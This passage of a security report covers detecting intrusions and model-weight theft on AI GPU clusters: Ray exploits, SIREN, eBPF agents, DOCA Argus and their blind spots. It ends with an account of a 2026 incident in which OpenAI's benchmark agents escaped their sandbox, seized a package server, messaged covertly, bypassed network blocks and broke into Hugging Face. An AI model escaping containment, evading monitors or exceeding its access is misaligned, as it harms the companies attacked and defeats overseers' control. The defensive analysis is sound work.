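Lumelsky and Elbaz think the operation could have started in September 2024, 14 months before it was discovered. They also infer from the style of the comments that a language model wrote much of the code. Their figure of more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It is not a count of victims, and it includes some honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers. The growth since 2024 is unclear because the article puts that year's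 total at "a few thousand" servers, but one of its chart captions describes a tenfold increase, which would imply more than 20,000 in 2024.

Three days after that report, Saglam's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025) announced the login that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. The login requires every node and user to present a secret token shared across the cluster. At first, operators had to switch it on themselves, and GCVE's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) records that default as a separate vulnerability. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 uses tokens by default on many single-machine clusters, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. The tokens don't expire, and because they are shared, they don't identify who submitted a job.

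The maintainers still want operators to isolate the network, but isolation alone isn't enough either. In August 2026 CISA added another Ray flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, as Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. Versions before 2.52.0 did not properly protect the dashboard against attacks through a web browser. An engineer's browser may be inside the trusted network while it displays a page from outside.

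### Telling a miner from a training run

If a team runs Ray inside a Slurm allocation, Slurm's records are of little use for finding an intruder's jobs, because they show only one long job under the team's account. Ray's job history lists each job separately, with its command and output. An operator could compare this history with the system through which staff normally submit work and investigate any job that appears only in Ray. Like login records, the history should be sent to a separate server as it is written.

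Average utilisation across a cluster can hide a miner. On the cluster with thousands of nodes, the processors were fully busy on 60% of the nodes. An alert set at 90% of the cluster's total capacity would not have gone off, but monitoring each node would have shown hundreds at their limit with no job to explain the load.

Ray's own GPU figures can also be misleading. Lumelsky and Elbaz found a machine where programs occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray reported 0% GPU use, and concluded that the machine was running a hidden miner. A model server waiting for requests could produce the same figures, because it keeps the model in memory while the GPU does nothing. Power readings could distinguish the two, since a miner draws far more power than a waiting server, which draws little more than idle power. A meter in the rack is the best source because an intruder on the node can't change its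 readings.

The table compares what an operator could expect to see. These expectations follow from how the programs work, so a site would have to test them on its own jobs before relying on them.

| Record | Training on many nodes | GPU mining | Harmless work that looks like mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Rises and falls on all nodes together, with pauses for checkpoints | Steady, with no link between nodes | A long simulation |
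| Traffic between nodes | Heavy in every step | Almost none | Many separate single-GPU jobs |
| Storage | Reads training data and writes checkpoints | Almost none | A program that saves only its final result |
| Internet traffic | Often none | A small, lasting connection to an outside address | A monitoring tool that reports to its vendor |

Each record alone would produce false alarms, but few legitimate jobs resemble mining in all four. The comparison works less well when a miner shares nodes with a training job, because the job's activity hides most of the differences. The training job may slow down on every node, because the other nodes wait for the slowest one.

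The simplest defence is to monitor and restrict network traffic. Checking flow records against a list of known mining pools catches careless miners, but an attacker can avoid detection by sending the traffic through a relay. Letting GPU nodes contact only approved addresses is a stronger defence, because it would also block most reverse shells. In both campaigns, the attackers found vulnerable servers by making them contact a public testing service, so an unexplained request from a GPU node to an unfamiliar domain could be an early warning. The machines infected in 2025 also fetched updates from GitLab every 15 minutes. Researchers rarely use GitLab at such regular intervals all night, so this pattern could also be a sign of infection.

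### SIREN: identifying a program by its contents

Names are easy to fake, and one of the 2025 miners used the name of a Python interpreter. Antivirus detection was inconsistent. In 2024, none of 59 products recognised a script that the intruders used to try to gain root, and in 2025 only 28 of 65 recognised a miner.

*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) uses fuzzy hashes to identify software on supercomputers. A fuzzy hash divides a file into pieces at points that depend on its contents, computes a short value for each piece and joins the values. Two versions of a program share many pieces, so their fuzzy hashes are similar, whereas an ordinary checksum changes completely if one byte of the file changes. The comparison counts the edits needed to turn one hash into the other and converts the count to a score from 0 to 100.

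SIREN collects data by adding a small library of its own when Linux loads the shared libraries a program needs. This library records details such as the program file's location, size and owner. For programs in users' own folders, it also takes fuzzy hashes of the whole file, the readable text inside it, the names of its functions and variables, and the lists of compilers, libraries and software modules associated with it. The library sends the data to a central database in messages that it never resends, so that a fault in SIREN doesn't hold up a job. Lost messages left gaps in the data for about 0.02% of jobs.

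Jakobsche and colleagues tested SIREN on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with about 12,000 GPUs. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 12 volunteers ran 13,448 jobs with about 2.3 million processes. One volunteer ran 88% of the jobs and used only standard system tools. Just 9,042 of the processes came from programs in users' own folders.

File and folder names were enough to label all of these programs except one group of 17 processes. SIREN compared the unknown program with the labelled ones and matched it perfectly on all six hashes to a copy of ICON, a climate and weather model. The unknown program's libraries also included some for climate data. The next closest copy of ICON scored 96 for modules, 100 for compilers, 100 for libraries, 83 for the whole file, 90 for its text and 100 for its function names, an average of 94.8. Some other copies scored 0 on the whole file but still 82 on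 the function names, so it helps to hash several features.

This is only one identification, and it was easy because the database already contained an identical copy. Jakobsche and colleagues did not test SIREN on a miner or a deliberately disguised program, or measure how often it matches unrelated programs. The known labels also came from names that users chose.

### What a disguise would do to SIREN

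Renaming a miner doesn't change its fuzzy hash, so SIREN could recognise it under any name if the database held a sample of it. Even without a sample, a program named after Python that resembles no known copy of Python would be worth investigating.

The 2025 intruders would have avoided much of SIREN's detection without trying. To save time, SIREN doesn't take fuzzy hashes of program files in system folders, where the group installed one of its miners. Another of its miner packages was a statically linked build, which contains all its libraries and so skips the loading step that SIREN depends on. SIREN also doesn't cover programs inside containers, and Ray runs in containers on Kubernetes clusters. An intruder who knew about SIREN could clear the setting that loads it.

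Some of these gaps look fixable. An operator could find the added miner by comparing the files in the system folders with the list of files that the operating system's packages installed. Compressed or scrambled programs are harder to identify, because their fuzzy hashes resemble nothing in the database. An unknown program is weak evidence of an intrusion at a university, where researchers compile their own software every day, but a company whose training cluster runs a short list of programs could raise an alert on every unknown one.

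That would still not catch an intruder who uses only the tools already on the machine, which are enough to copy a checkpoint. SIREN recorded the standard Linux copy command 11,655 times during the LUMI test, but it doesn't log which files a command copies.

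## Endpoint detection on GPU nodes: host agents and BlueField network cards

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records the file activity that SIREN leaves out. It uses an agent, a program that runs continuously on the monitored machine and logs what other programs do. On Linux, an agent typically logs each program that starts, along with its full command and the account that ran it. It also logs file opens, network connections and privilege changes, such as a process switching from an ordinary user to root.

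In the example of the 512-shard checkpoint, the storage log showed that one node had opened every shard. An agent on that node could also record that the standard copy command opened the files, that it ran in the researcher's interactive session, and that another program in the session connected to an outside address ten minutes later.

### How an agent observes the kernel

A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file or a connection. An agent that observes the kernel therefore covers every program that makes these calls, whatever logs the program keeps.

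The older method is a kernel module, code that the operator loads into the running kernel. A bug in a module can crash the whole machine. Modules also depend on internal details that change between kernel versions, so each version needs its own build (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026, *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*).

The newer method is eBPF, which lets an operator run small programs inside the kernel. Linux runs a program only if a check first shows that it will finish and use only the memory it is allowed to use. The operator attaches each program to a point in the kernel, such as the function that opens files, and the program runs whenever the kernel reaches that point. Houssel and colleagues consider eBPF the most promising method, and most of the newer tools they reviewed use it.

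How far an analyst can trust the log depends on where the eBPF program attaches. A program at the start of a system call reads the file name from the calling program's memory, and an attacker may be able to change the name before the kernel uses it, so that the log shows a harmless name for a sensitive file. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take an argument of this kind. An eBPF program attached to the Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks, where the kernel makes its own permission checks, resists this attack much better because it runs after the kernel has copied the arguments.

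### What monitoring costs

Published overhead figures range from nearly zero to 26%, mostly because the tests measured different things. Wilson (*Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes*, 2021) tested four small eBPF scripts on a university cluster he helped run. Holanda Rusu (*DenyRoot*, 2026), at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, measured a tool that watches only for processes changing to another user's identity and can block them. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) reports the overhead of checking file opens against a security policy.

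| Test | Activity monitored | Hardware and workload | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | DNS lookups, user switches, SSH tunnels, outside connections | One to eight 28-core nodes running the Linpack benchmark | At most 0.41% on one node, inconclusive on eight |
| Houssel and colleagues | One type of event per test | A 24-core server handling web requests, writing files or starting processes | 0.8% to 13% more processor time |
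| Holanda Rusu, preliminary test | System calls | Supercomputer nodes | Up to 11% |
| Holanda Rusu, DenyRoot | Changes of user identity | Up to eight GPU nodes running GROMACS, a molecular simulation program | Under 0.25% |
| *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* | File opens | A laptop opening and closing a file repeatedly | 18% to 26% per call |

The highest percentage in the table is the least worrying. Opening and closing a file on the laptop took 1,318 nanoseconds, and the monitor added at most 341. Over the 512 shards, the monitor would add less than 0.2 milliseconds to a read that takes more than three minutes.

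The 13% is processor time, measured with the least efficient of the eBPF methods on a server that did nothing but write 50,000 files of 512 KB. The CPUs on a GPU node often have time to spare, so extra work for them need not slow the job.

Holanda Rusu's 11% is more relevant to a cluster. Compute nodes make thousands of system calls per second and hardly any of them matter to a SOC, so a tool that examines them all does mostly useless work. He has similar objections to auditd, the audit system built into Linux. It writes events to disk and sends them over a network that the job may also be using. When its buffer fills up, the kernel makes the program that caused the event wait until there is room. DenyRoot adds little overhead because processes rarely change identity. Training jobs also open checkpoints rarely compared with everything else they do, so a monitor that watches only for that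 should add little overhead too.

Low overhead can also mean that a tool is losing events. Houssel and colleagues tested five open-source research systems that record how files and processes affect one another. Four lost 90–100% of the events in most tests. The fifth, eAudit, lost none, but it added 12% overhead to the file test and left later software to connect the events. The better-supported open-source agents, such as Tetragon, also lost many events when they monitored a lot of system calls. InfoQ's *eBPF for Security Observability* nevertheless calls Tetragon ready for production. That could be true if the operator monitors only a few kinds of event, but the operator should check by generating a known number of events and counting how many reach the log.

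None of these tests covers a commercial EDR product, and except for Houssel and colleagues, the testers were measuring tools they had built themselves.

### Why operators of synchronised training resist agents

Wilson wrote that an agent costing even 1–2% has little chance of adoption on a supercomputer. Average cost isn't the only problem, because one late node delays a synchronised step for all the others. If each of N nodes has an independent probability p of a delay in a given step, then:

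P(step delayed) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 10,000 nodes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pausing during a step, the chance that at least one of them delays the step is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. With one-second steps, each node would pause about once every 2 hours and 47 minutes, about as often as an agent might fetch new detection rules. If each pause lasted 20 milliseconds, a node on its own would lose 0.0002% of its time, but the whole job would run about 1.3% slower, equivalent to switching off 125 nodes. For only 1% of steps to be delayed, each node's probability of pausing would have to fall to about one in a million.

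Small tests can't detect this. On eight nodes, the same agent would delay about one step in 1,250 and slow the job by less than 0.002%. Wilson's eight-node results varied far more than that between identical runs. When he paired the runs with and without monitoring in the order he ran them, the scripts appeared to reduce performance by 1.62% in the first pair and improve it by 1.46% in the second. Holanda Rusu's largest published run also used eight nodes. To learn how an agent will affect a 10,000-node job, an operator would have to record the longest pauses on each node and apply the formula, or test at full scale.

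Slow nodes are a common problem, but research on their causes gives little reason to blame security software. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined five months of records from a ByteDance training cluster and found that 42.5% of jobs ran at least 10% slower because of slow nodes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a training run with 504 GPUs, attributes most of ByteDance's delays to uneven division of the work and to pauses while Python frees unused memory. *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) lists background noise as one cause, but in one of its experiments the same GPU was the slowest in 98% of the steps, a pattern that random interruptions by an agent wouldn't produce. An agent that did cause delays might escape notice, though. The operators of the 504-GPU run didn't measure the speed of each step and identified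 slow nodes only by comparing sessions.

Some remedies for other interruptions would also work for agents. *SIGMA* (2025), a system for training models on new hardware, turns off Python's automatic memory clean-up and runs it at fixed intervals instead. An operator could likewise schedule an agent's periodic work for the same moment on every node, or for the pauses between jobs. Reserving a processor core for system software would help with the part of the agent that runs as an ordinary program, but not with eBPF programs, which generally run on whichever core triggered them.

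### The CrowdStrike outage and the risk of updates

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for Falcon, its EDR product. The update contained new detection data, which Falcon read inside the Windows kernel. The fault crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and many of them needed repair by hand. The update did not affect Linux, but an agent on a GPU node carries the same kind of risk if its vendor can change what runs in the kernel on every node at once.

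Falcon for Linux can run with a kernel module or in a user mode that doesn't need one. OSNexus' *CrowdStrike with QuantaStor* (2025), a storage vendor's guide, reports that kernel mode used to be the usual choice because it performed somewhat better, but that preferences shifted after the outage. OSNexus recommends user mode for its own storage servers. User mode reduces the risk of a crash, but the agent can still use too much memory or block something a job needs.

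Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the failure of one GPU might force it to restart a training job on 16,000 GPUs. An agent update that crashed only one node in a thousand could therefore stop such a job. Meta was already interrupting training at least once a day for maintenance, including kernel upgrades, and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. An operator with a similar routine could update agents during these interruptions, starting with a few nodes, but would need to turn off the unattended upgrades that many agents perform.

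HackerNoon's *CrowdStrike Can Manipulate Your Clock* examined the Linux services of four commercial products, including Falcon, and found that none used the operating system's built-in means of restricting what a service may do. An AI developer that installs an unrestricted agent running as root is trusting the vendor with its model weights, because the agent can read any checkpoint on the node's local disk and often on mounted storage too. Anyone who takes over the vendor's update system can read the same files.

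### What a host agent can't record

A host agent runs on the same machine as the intruder it is supposed to detect, and an intruder with root can stop most agents. The InfoQ article describes an investigation in which the security team found nothing useful in its logs because the attacker had started by stopping the program that forwarded them. As with login records, sending each entry to another machine immediately preserves the entries made before the agent was stopped. The central system can also raise an alert when a node that is still running jobs stops reporting.

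DenyRoot is designed to prevent an intruder from getting root by refusing unauthorised changes of identity. Holanda Rusu acknowledges that it doesn't stop attacks on the kernel itself or on programs that already have root rights. The intruders of 2020 may have used a flaw in the kernel or in such a program.

Even an intact agent records little of what happens on the GPU. It can record that a process opened the GPU device, but the process then usually submits work by writing directly to memory it shares with the device, without a system call for each task. The agent also doesn't normally examine GPU memory, which holds the weights whenever a model is running. An intruder who has taken over a model server can read the weights there without opening a checkpoint file, so an alert on shard opens would not go off.

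RDMA transfers cause a similar gap, because an agent could record a program's request to the kernel to set up a transfer but not the data, which then bypass the kernel. *Securing High-Speed AI Networks* explains that variants of GPUDirect extend this to GPU memory, so a network card can send weights straight from a GPU to another node, and a storage drive can write straight into a GPU. Recording the set-up wouldn't help much, because every training process does the same thing when it starts.

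This mostly hides movement inside the cluster. An intruder could copy weights from a GPU node to a less closely monitored machine without leaving file or connection records on the first node. To get the weights out of the cluster, the intruder would normally have to use an ordinary internet connection, which the agent on the last machine and the sensors at the network boundary can both record. Agents are therefore most useful on the few machines that can reach the internet, where a small slowdown also doesn't delay training.

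### How DOCA Argus inspects a host from its network card

Moving the monitor off the host would remove the intruder's easiest target. BlueField is a network card from NVIDIA with its own processors, memory and operating system, which the company calls a data processing unit (DPU). Argus is a monitoring service that runs on the card and reads the host's memory through direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads memory without using the host's processor. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes the process:

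1. Argus identifies the version of the Linux kernel on the host and applies a map of where that version keeps its records of processes, open files and connections.
2. It reads selected regions of the host's memory and decodes them into lists of processes, threads, files, connections and kernel modules.
3. It checks these against a set of rules, and sends the results as events, which describe normal activity, or alerts, which someone should investigate.
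4. It waits for a set time and scans again.

Argus flags a process whose input comes from a remote connection, which is how the reverse shells in the ShadowRay attacks worked. It also compares fingerprints of programs and libraries with those in the original container image, so a miner added by an intruder would stand out even if it were named like a Python interpreter. Copying a checkpoint with the image's own tools wouldn't trigger this alert. Argus can also flag a known program that runs with unexpected arguments, but that is more practical on a model server, which does the same thing all day, than on a node where researchers experiment.

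The most useful alert for data theft is triggered when a TCP connection has sent more than a set amount of data. Flow records can show the same volume, but Argus also identifies the process, its container and the files it has open. An analyst could see in one place that a process sending 500 GB to an unfamiliar address also has checkpoint shards open. Argus doesn't establish that the data came from those shards. The guide doesn't describe Argus blocking the connection, so another system or a person has to respond.

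### Root on the host and the limits of Argus

An intruder with root on the host can't find Argus in the process list and stop it, because Argus runs on the BlueField card, which is a separate computer. This is an advantage over a host agent, but it depends on how the operator has set up the card. BlueField's zero-trust mode prevents the host's administrator from managing the card. Without it, an intruder with root on the host may still be able to reach the card or change its configuration.

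Root also gives the intruder control over the memory that Argus reads. A malicious kernel module could alter the kernel's records, for example by removing a process from the list that most tools read. Argus has an alert for hidden processes and reports newly loaded modules, so it should detect simple tampering, but the guide doesn't explain how well these checks work against someone who knows what Argus looks for. The intruder could also restart the host with different settings, so the SOC should investigate any unplanned restart.

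Periodic scanning can miss short events. If the thief's program reads the 512 shards one after another at 10 gigabytes per second, each file is open for about 0.4 seconds. A scan every ten seconds would catch about 20 of them, which is enough to raise suspicion, but the storage log would list all 512. A program that starts and finishes between two scans could leave no trace in Argus. Operators can set the interval, but the guide gives no default value, and shorter intervals presumably mean more work for the card and more reads of the host's memory.

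Argus reports TCP connections but not the RDMA transfers that carry most of a cluster's data. It reports the commands that people type in bash but not in other shells. It sends GPU measurements every second and reports the links between processes and devices, but the guide doesn't document the individual measurements or mention any inspection of what GPU memory contains. Argus tracks processes, files and threads only up to configurable limits, and it sends a message when it reaches one. The SOC should treat that message as a sign of a possible attempt to hide something.

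Argus needs a BlueField-3 card or newer, and NVIDIA has tested it with only one family of virtualisation software. It also needs the host to give devices broad access to memory, as many GPU clusters already do for speed. This makes the card a valuable target, because someone who took it over could read the host's memory, including any weights there. Argus also conflicts with confidential computing, which RAND recommends for protecting weights. Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the rest of the system, so Argus, which reads memory from outside, shouldn't be able to decode much of it.

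The Argus service guide contains no published tests to support some of NVIDIA's claims. *NVIDIA Brings Cybersecurity to Every AI Factory* (Ozery) claims that Argus detects threats "up to 1,000x faster" than other agentless tools and has no effect on system performance. The second claim is plausible because the card does the analysis, but scans still use some of the host's memory bandwidth, and the delay formula shows why an operator would want figures from many nodes. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes container monitoring as continuous and in real time, but the service waits between scans.

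One version of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* says Argus doesn't violate privacy because it takes information only from the kernel's data structures. But the current version lists bash commands among the things Argus reports, and bash keeps its command history in its own memory, outside those structures. Commands can contain passwords and file names, so operators should restrict access to Argus records as they would to any other sensitive log.

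### How mature GPU detection is

In *GPUs, the next frontier for security professionals* (2026), a talk at the Linux conference SCALE, Ted Gould describes how the malware CoffeeLoader uses the GPU to hide from security software. Gould is lead engineer at the start-up Stealthium and is building an EDR product for GPUs. CoffeeLoader sends an encrypted program to the GPU, decrypts it there and copies the result back, so security software watching the CPU doesn't see the decryption. The malware still has to run the decrypted program on the CPU, where an agent can record what it does, so this method delays detection more than it prevents it.

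LeftoverLocals, another of Gould's examples, is harder for a host agent to detect. On some GPUs, a program could read data that an earlier program had left in a small, fast area of memory. Gould puts the leak at about 181 MB per query to a language model. The reading happens entirely on the GPU, so a host agent has no file open or connection to record. The flaw was demonstrated on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs. NVIDIA GPUs, which most AI clusters use, were not affected. Clearing the memory between programs fixes the flaw and is better than trying to detect it.

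Research on detecting attacks inside the GPU is at an early stage. *ShadowScope* (2025) records signals, such as patterns in hardware use, while a trusted GPU program runs, and compares later runs with them. It detected four types of attack, at rates of up to 100%. A version that relies on additional hardware in the GPU reduced performance by 4.6%. If training slowed by the same amount, a 10,000-node cluster would lose the work of more than 400 nodes. The method also needs a reference recording for every trusted program, which is realistic for a model server but much less so for researchers who change their code daily.

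Attackers can exploit some memory errors in GPU programs. Developers use Compute Sanitizer to find such errors, but *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) tested it on three GPU platforms and found several systematic gaps.

Operators could make better use of the data that GPUs already produce. The summary of *It's Not the CPU's Fault*, an April 2026 conference talk, argues that SIEMs miss attacks on GPUs and on the small controllers that let administrators manage servers remotely. It proposes feeding GPU measurements and the controllers' logs into the SIEM, and names incompatible protocols, isolated networks and the volume of data as the main difficulties. Fault monitoring already collects much of this data, so for many clusters the work would be connecting it to security records.

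Gould ends with four steps for 2026: include GPUs in security monitoring, verify that GPU memory is cleared between users, look for misuse of models, and keep a tamper-evident record of every GPU operation. He presents GPU monitoring as something organisations still have to do, and his slides give no detection rate or overhead for Stealthium's product.

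## The July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face

Even complete records from a cluster help only if staff act on them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI received an alert about its own AI agents two weeks before those agents broke into another company. Staff investigated the alert, correctly identified the evaluation it came from, and let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. In July, agents running on two of those models left their isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for solutions to the benchmark's tasks.

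Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a table of events, most of them timed to the minute.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | Port-sweep alert at OpenAI | Staff trace it to an evaluation and let the run continue |
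| Sunday 5 July | Outage and administrator-level compromise of an OpenAI server | OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes evaluations on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Correlated anomalies at Hugging Face | Hugging Face removes the intruder and discloses the incident on 16 July |
| Sunday 19 July | Alert on unusual identity activity at OpenAI | Staff stop the evaluation |
| Monday 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies link their investigations |

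All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends, the second during the Independence Day holiday. The timing may be chance, but it probably meant that whoever was on call made the first decision each time.

### The port-sweep alert of 27 June

In a port sweep, a program tries to connect to many machines or services to learn which ones answer. Intruders, administrators and testers all do this to map networks. When a monitoring tool detected a sweep in OpenAI's research environment, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were exchanging messages through an internal server meant only to supply them with software packages, and were using it to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop.

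OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but one possible reason is that the evaluation was meant to have models attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so attack-like behaviour could pass for a side effect of the test. NCSA's analysts had a similar problem with the firms that tested the centre's defences. Analysts who rarely see a real intrusion also get used to finding innocent explanations.

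That explanation accounted for who was running the sweep, but not for its targets. A hired tester has an agreement listing the systems to attack, so an analyst can check an alert against it. The ExploitGym agents' task was inside a sandbox and did not call for scanning the research network. An analyst who compared the activity with the task would have had a reason to stop the run, whoever had started it.

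A phone call might settle the matter when an administrator logs in at 3 a.m., but it couldn't here either, because the researcher who started the evaluation could confirm having started it without knowing what the agents were doing at that moment.

Stopping the run would have limited the first compromise but not prevented it. Agents had obtained administrator access to the package server at 20:15 UTC on 26 June, and the first confirmed case of them running their own commands on it was on 29 June. Stopping would also have caused little disruption, because an evaluation consists of many separate attempts at tasks, which an operator can repeat later. Halting a synchronised training job, by contrast, can leave thousands of nodes idle.

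### The outage of 5 July and the restart

The agents used the package server so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. The next day an alert brought in responders, who found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories, added code that could run commands, and configuration changes. Someone clearly had administrator-level control of the server, which the agents had held for almost nine days.

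By the standards for an ordinary intrusion, OpenAI's response was quick and mostly sound. OpenAI took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI also withdrew a credential that many workloads had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

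OpenAI could treat this signal as resolved because it had found and fixed a flaw. The flaw explained how the agents had gained control, but not why they had tried. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of the agents' message exchange or its significance at that time. However, the responders of 27 June had identified the exchange, and around 26 May another internal team had noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. People in at least two parts of the company therefore had information that would have changed how the outage was understood.

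Rebuilding a server removes a human intruder's access, at least until he finds another way in. After the rebuild, OpenAI restarted the same kind of evaluation with the same kind of agents. During the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the old server, OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the later activity. The rebuild didn't change that model's weights, so the model kept whatever it had learned from this.

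The benchmark was also the same. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the exchange when they had a larger reasoning budget. Restarting long runs on possibly unsolvable tasks recreated the conditions that had first led agents to probe their surroundings.

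OpenAI could have restarted with a stopping rule, such as ending the run as soon as agents exchanged messages outside their official tools. Agents sent the first such message on the rebuilt server at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, about two and a half days before they obtained any internal data from Hugging Face. But the messages had taken a new form by then, so a rule written for the old form would have missed them.

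### Eleven days of unnoticed internet access

The rebuilt server handled three failed requests for outside addresses on 6 July, its first day online. The first successful connection came at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found another route. By 13 July agents again had administrator access to the package server. OpenAI discovered this access only after an alert on 19 July, and its report mentions no alerts from the earlier events.

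Some of these events look like better signals than the port sweep. A package server needs to contact only a short list of outside registries, so a request to any other address is suspicious even if it fails. Staff easily overlook blocked requests because they do no harm, but three on the first day after a rebuild suggested that something was still looking for a way out. OpenAI may have had trouble writing a general rule because some research workloads were allowed limited access to the web.

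The agents' reasoning was another source that nobody was monitoring closely enough. A model typically writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it acts. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents but had paid less attention to research workloads. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a claim by Harry Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI's description is less blunt but broadly consistent with that claim.

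### How Hugging Face found the intruder

The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. They first obtained internal data at 04:38 UTC and ran their first command at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from a single worker program that processes datasets to administrative access on several clusters. A SOC that waited until Monday morning to review alerts would have been too late to prevent this.

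According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's anomaly detection exposed the compromise through a combination of signals rather than a single alert. The system uses a language model to separate real signals from ordinary noise in security telemetry. The company doesn't list the signals in that combination or give the time of detection.

Several unusual signs together can justify an investigation when each alone would not. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one dataset job in 1,000 belongs to an attack, and that three unusual signs are each ten times as common in attacks as in harmless jobs. A job with one sign has about a 1% chance of being an attack, a job with two has about 9%, and a job with all three has about 50%. If analysts investigate only jobs with a chance above 20%, they would investigate only those with all three signs. The calculation assumes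 that the signs occur independently in harmless jobs, which isn't true if one software fault can cause all three.

Hugging Face seems to have had earlier warnings that it didn't escalate. Rob T. Lee co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a review by security executives. In his summary for the training organisation SANS, he reports that the reconnaissance produced low-confidence alerts, each below the threshold for escalation. OpenAI's failure was different, because its staff investigated an alert and decided against acting.

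Staff may also have been slow to see the more serious alerts. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If it meant the week starting on Monday, the agents had been running commands on its machines for at least 32 hours before they were detected. The company lists several improvements, including that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that weekend paging had been slower, although the company doesn't say that anyone missed a severe alert.

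The security vendor Elastic says that the intrusion followed a familiar path and that its own rules already watch for the types of behaviour involved. This is plausible, since the agents stole credentials and moved between clusters much as human intruders do, but it doesn't show that staff at a busy site would have noticed the resulting alerts among the others in time.

Hugging Face closed the two flaws in its dataset processing, replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised nodes and notified law enforcement. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because responders couldn't distinguish scattered pieces of benchmark code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Proving that every suspicious file was harmless would have taken longer than rebuilding the machines. SANS also reports that Hugging Face had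 contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it.

### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

In its first post, Hugging Face mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. Its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), appeared on 27 July, and the accompanying replay has a total of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, or groups of related actions. The company blog noze breaks the total down by day.

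| Day | Actions | Main activity, as noze labels it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox, setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through clusters and networks |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Data theft, persistence and clean-up |

More than a quarter of these actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face couldn't have recorded most of them itself. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article by the security company HiddenLayer, explains that Hugging Face combined its own logs with logs recovered from a third party's computing sandbox, which the agents had used as a base for the attack. Investigators rarely get an intruder's own working records, and most victims of a theft would have only their own logs.

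An analyst reading one action a minute would need about 294 hours, or 37 working days, to finish the whole record. The clusters average 2.8 actions each, so grouping reduces the work by less than two thirds. Hugging Face had language-model agents analyze the log. They rebuilt the sequence of events, collected addresses and other identifying traces, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and tried to separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. The developer Simon Willison quotes a lesson from the timeline in a post of the same name, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026): "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

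Hugging Face hasn't published an error rate for this analysis, and some of the evidence was misleading. SANS describes logs full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like malware. Much of the misleading evidence was a by-product of the agents' work, whereas a human intruder may plant false evidence on purpose. An analysis model could mistake an agent's written plan for an action the agent took, so investigators need to check important steps against records the agents couldn't write, such as storage logs and flow records.

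Other sources support parts of the reconstruction. OpenAI's records put the first command on a Hugging Face worker at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, the busiest day in Hugging Face's count. HiddenLayer found two public repositories where the agents had stored working material, and the first upload it recorded came 55 minutes after that command. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of the 544 objects it catalogued. The uploads cover only eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted about 108, so they can confirm the sequence during the escalation but provide little evidence about the rest.

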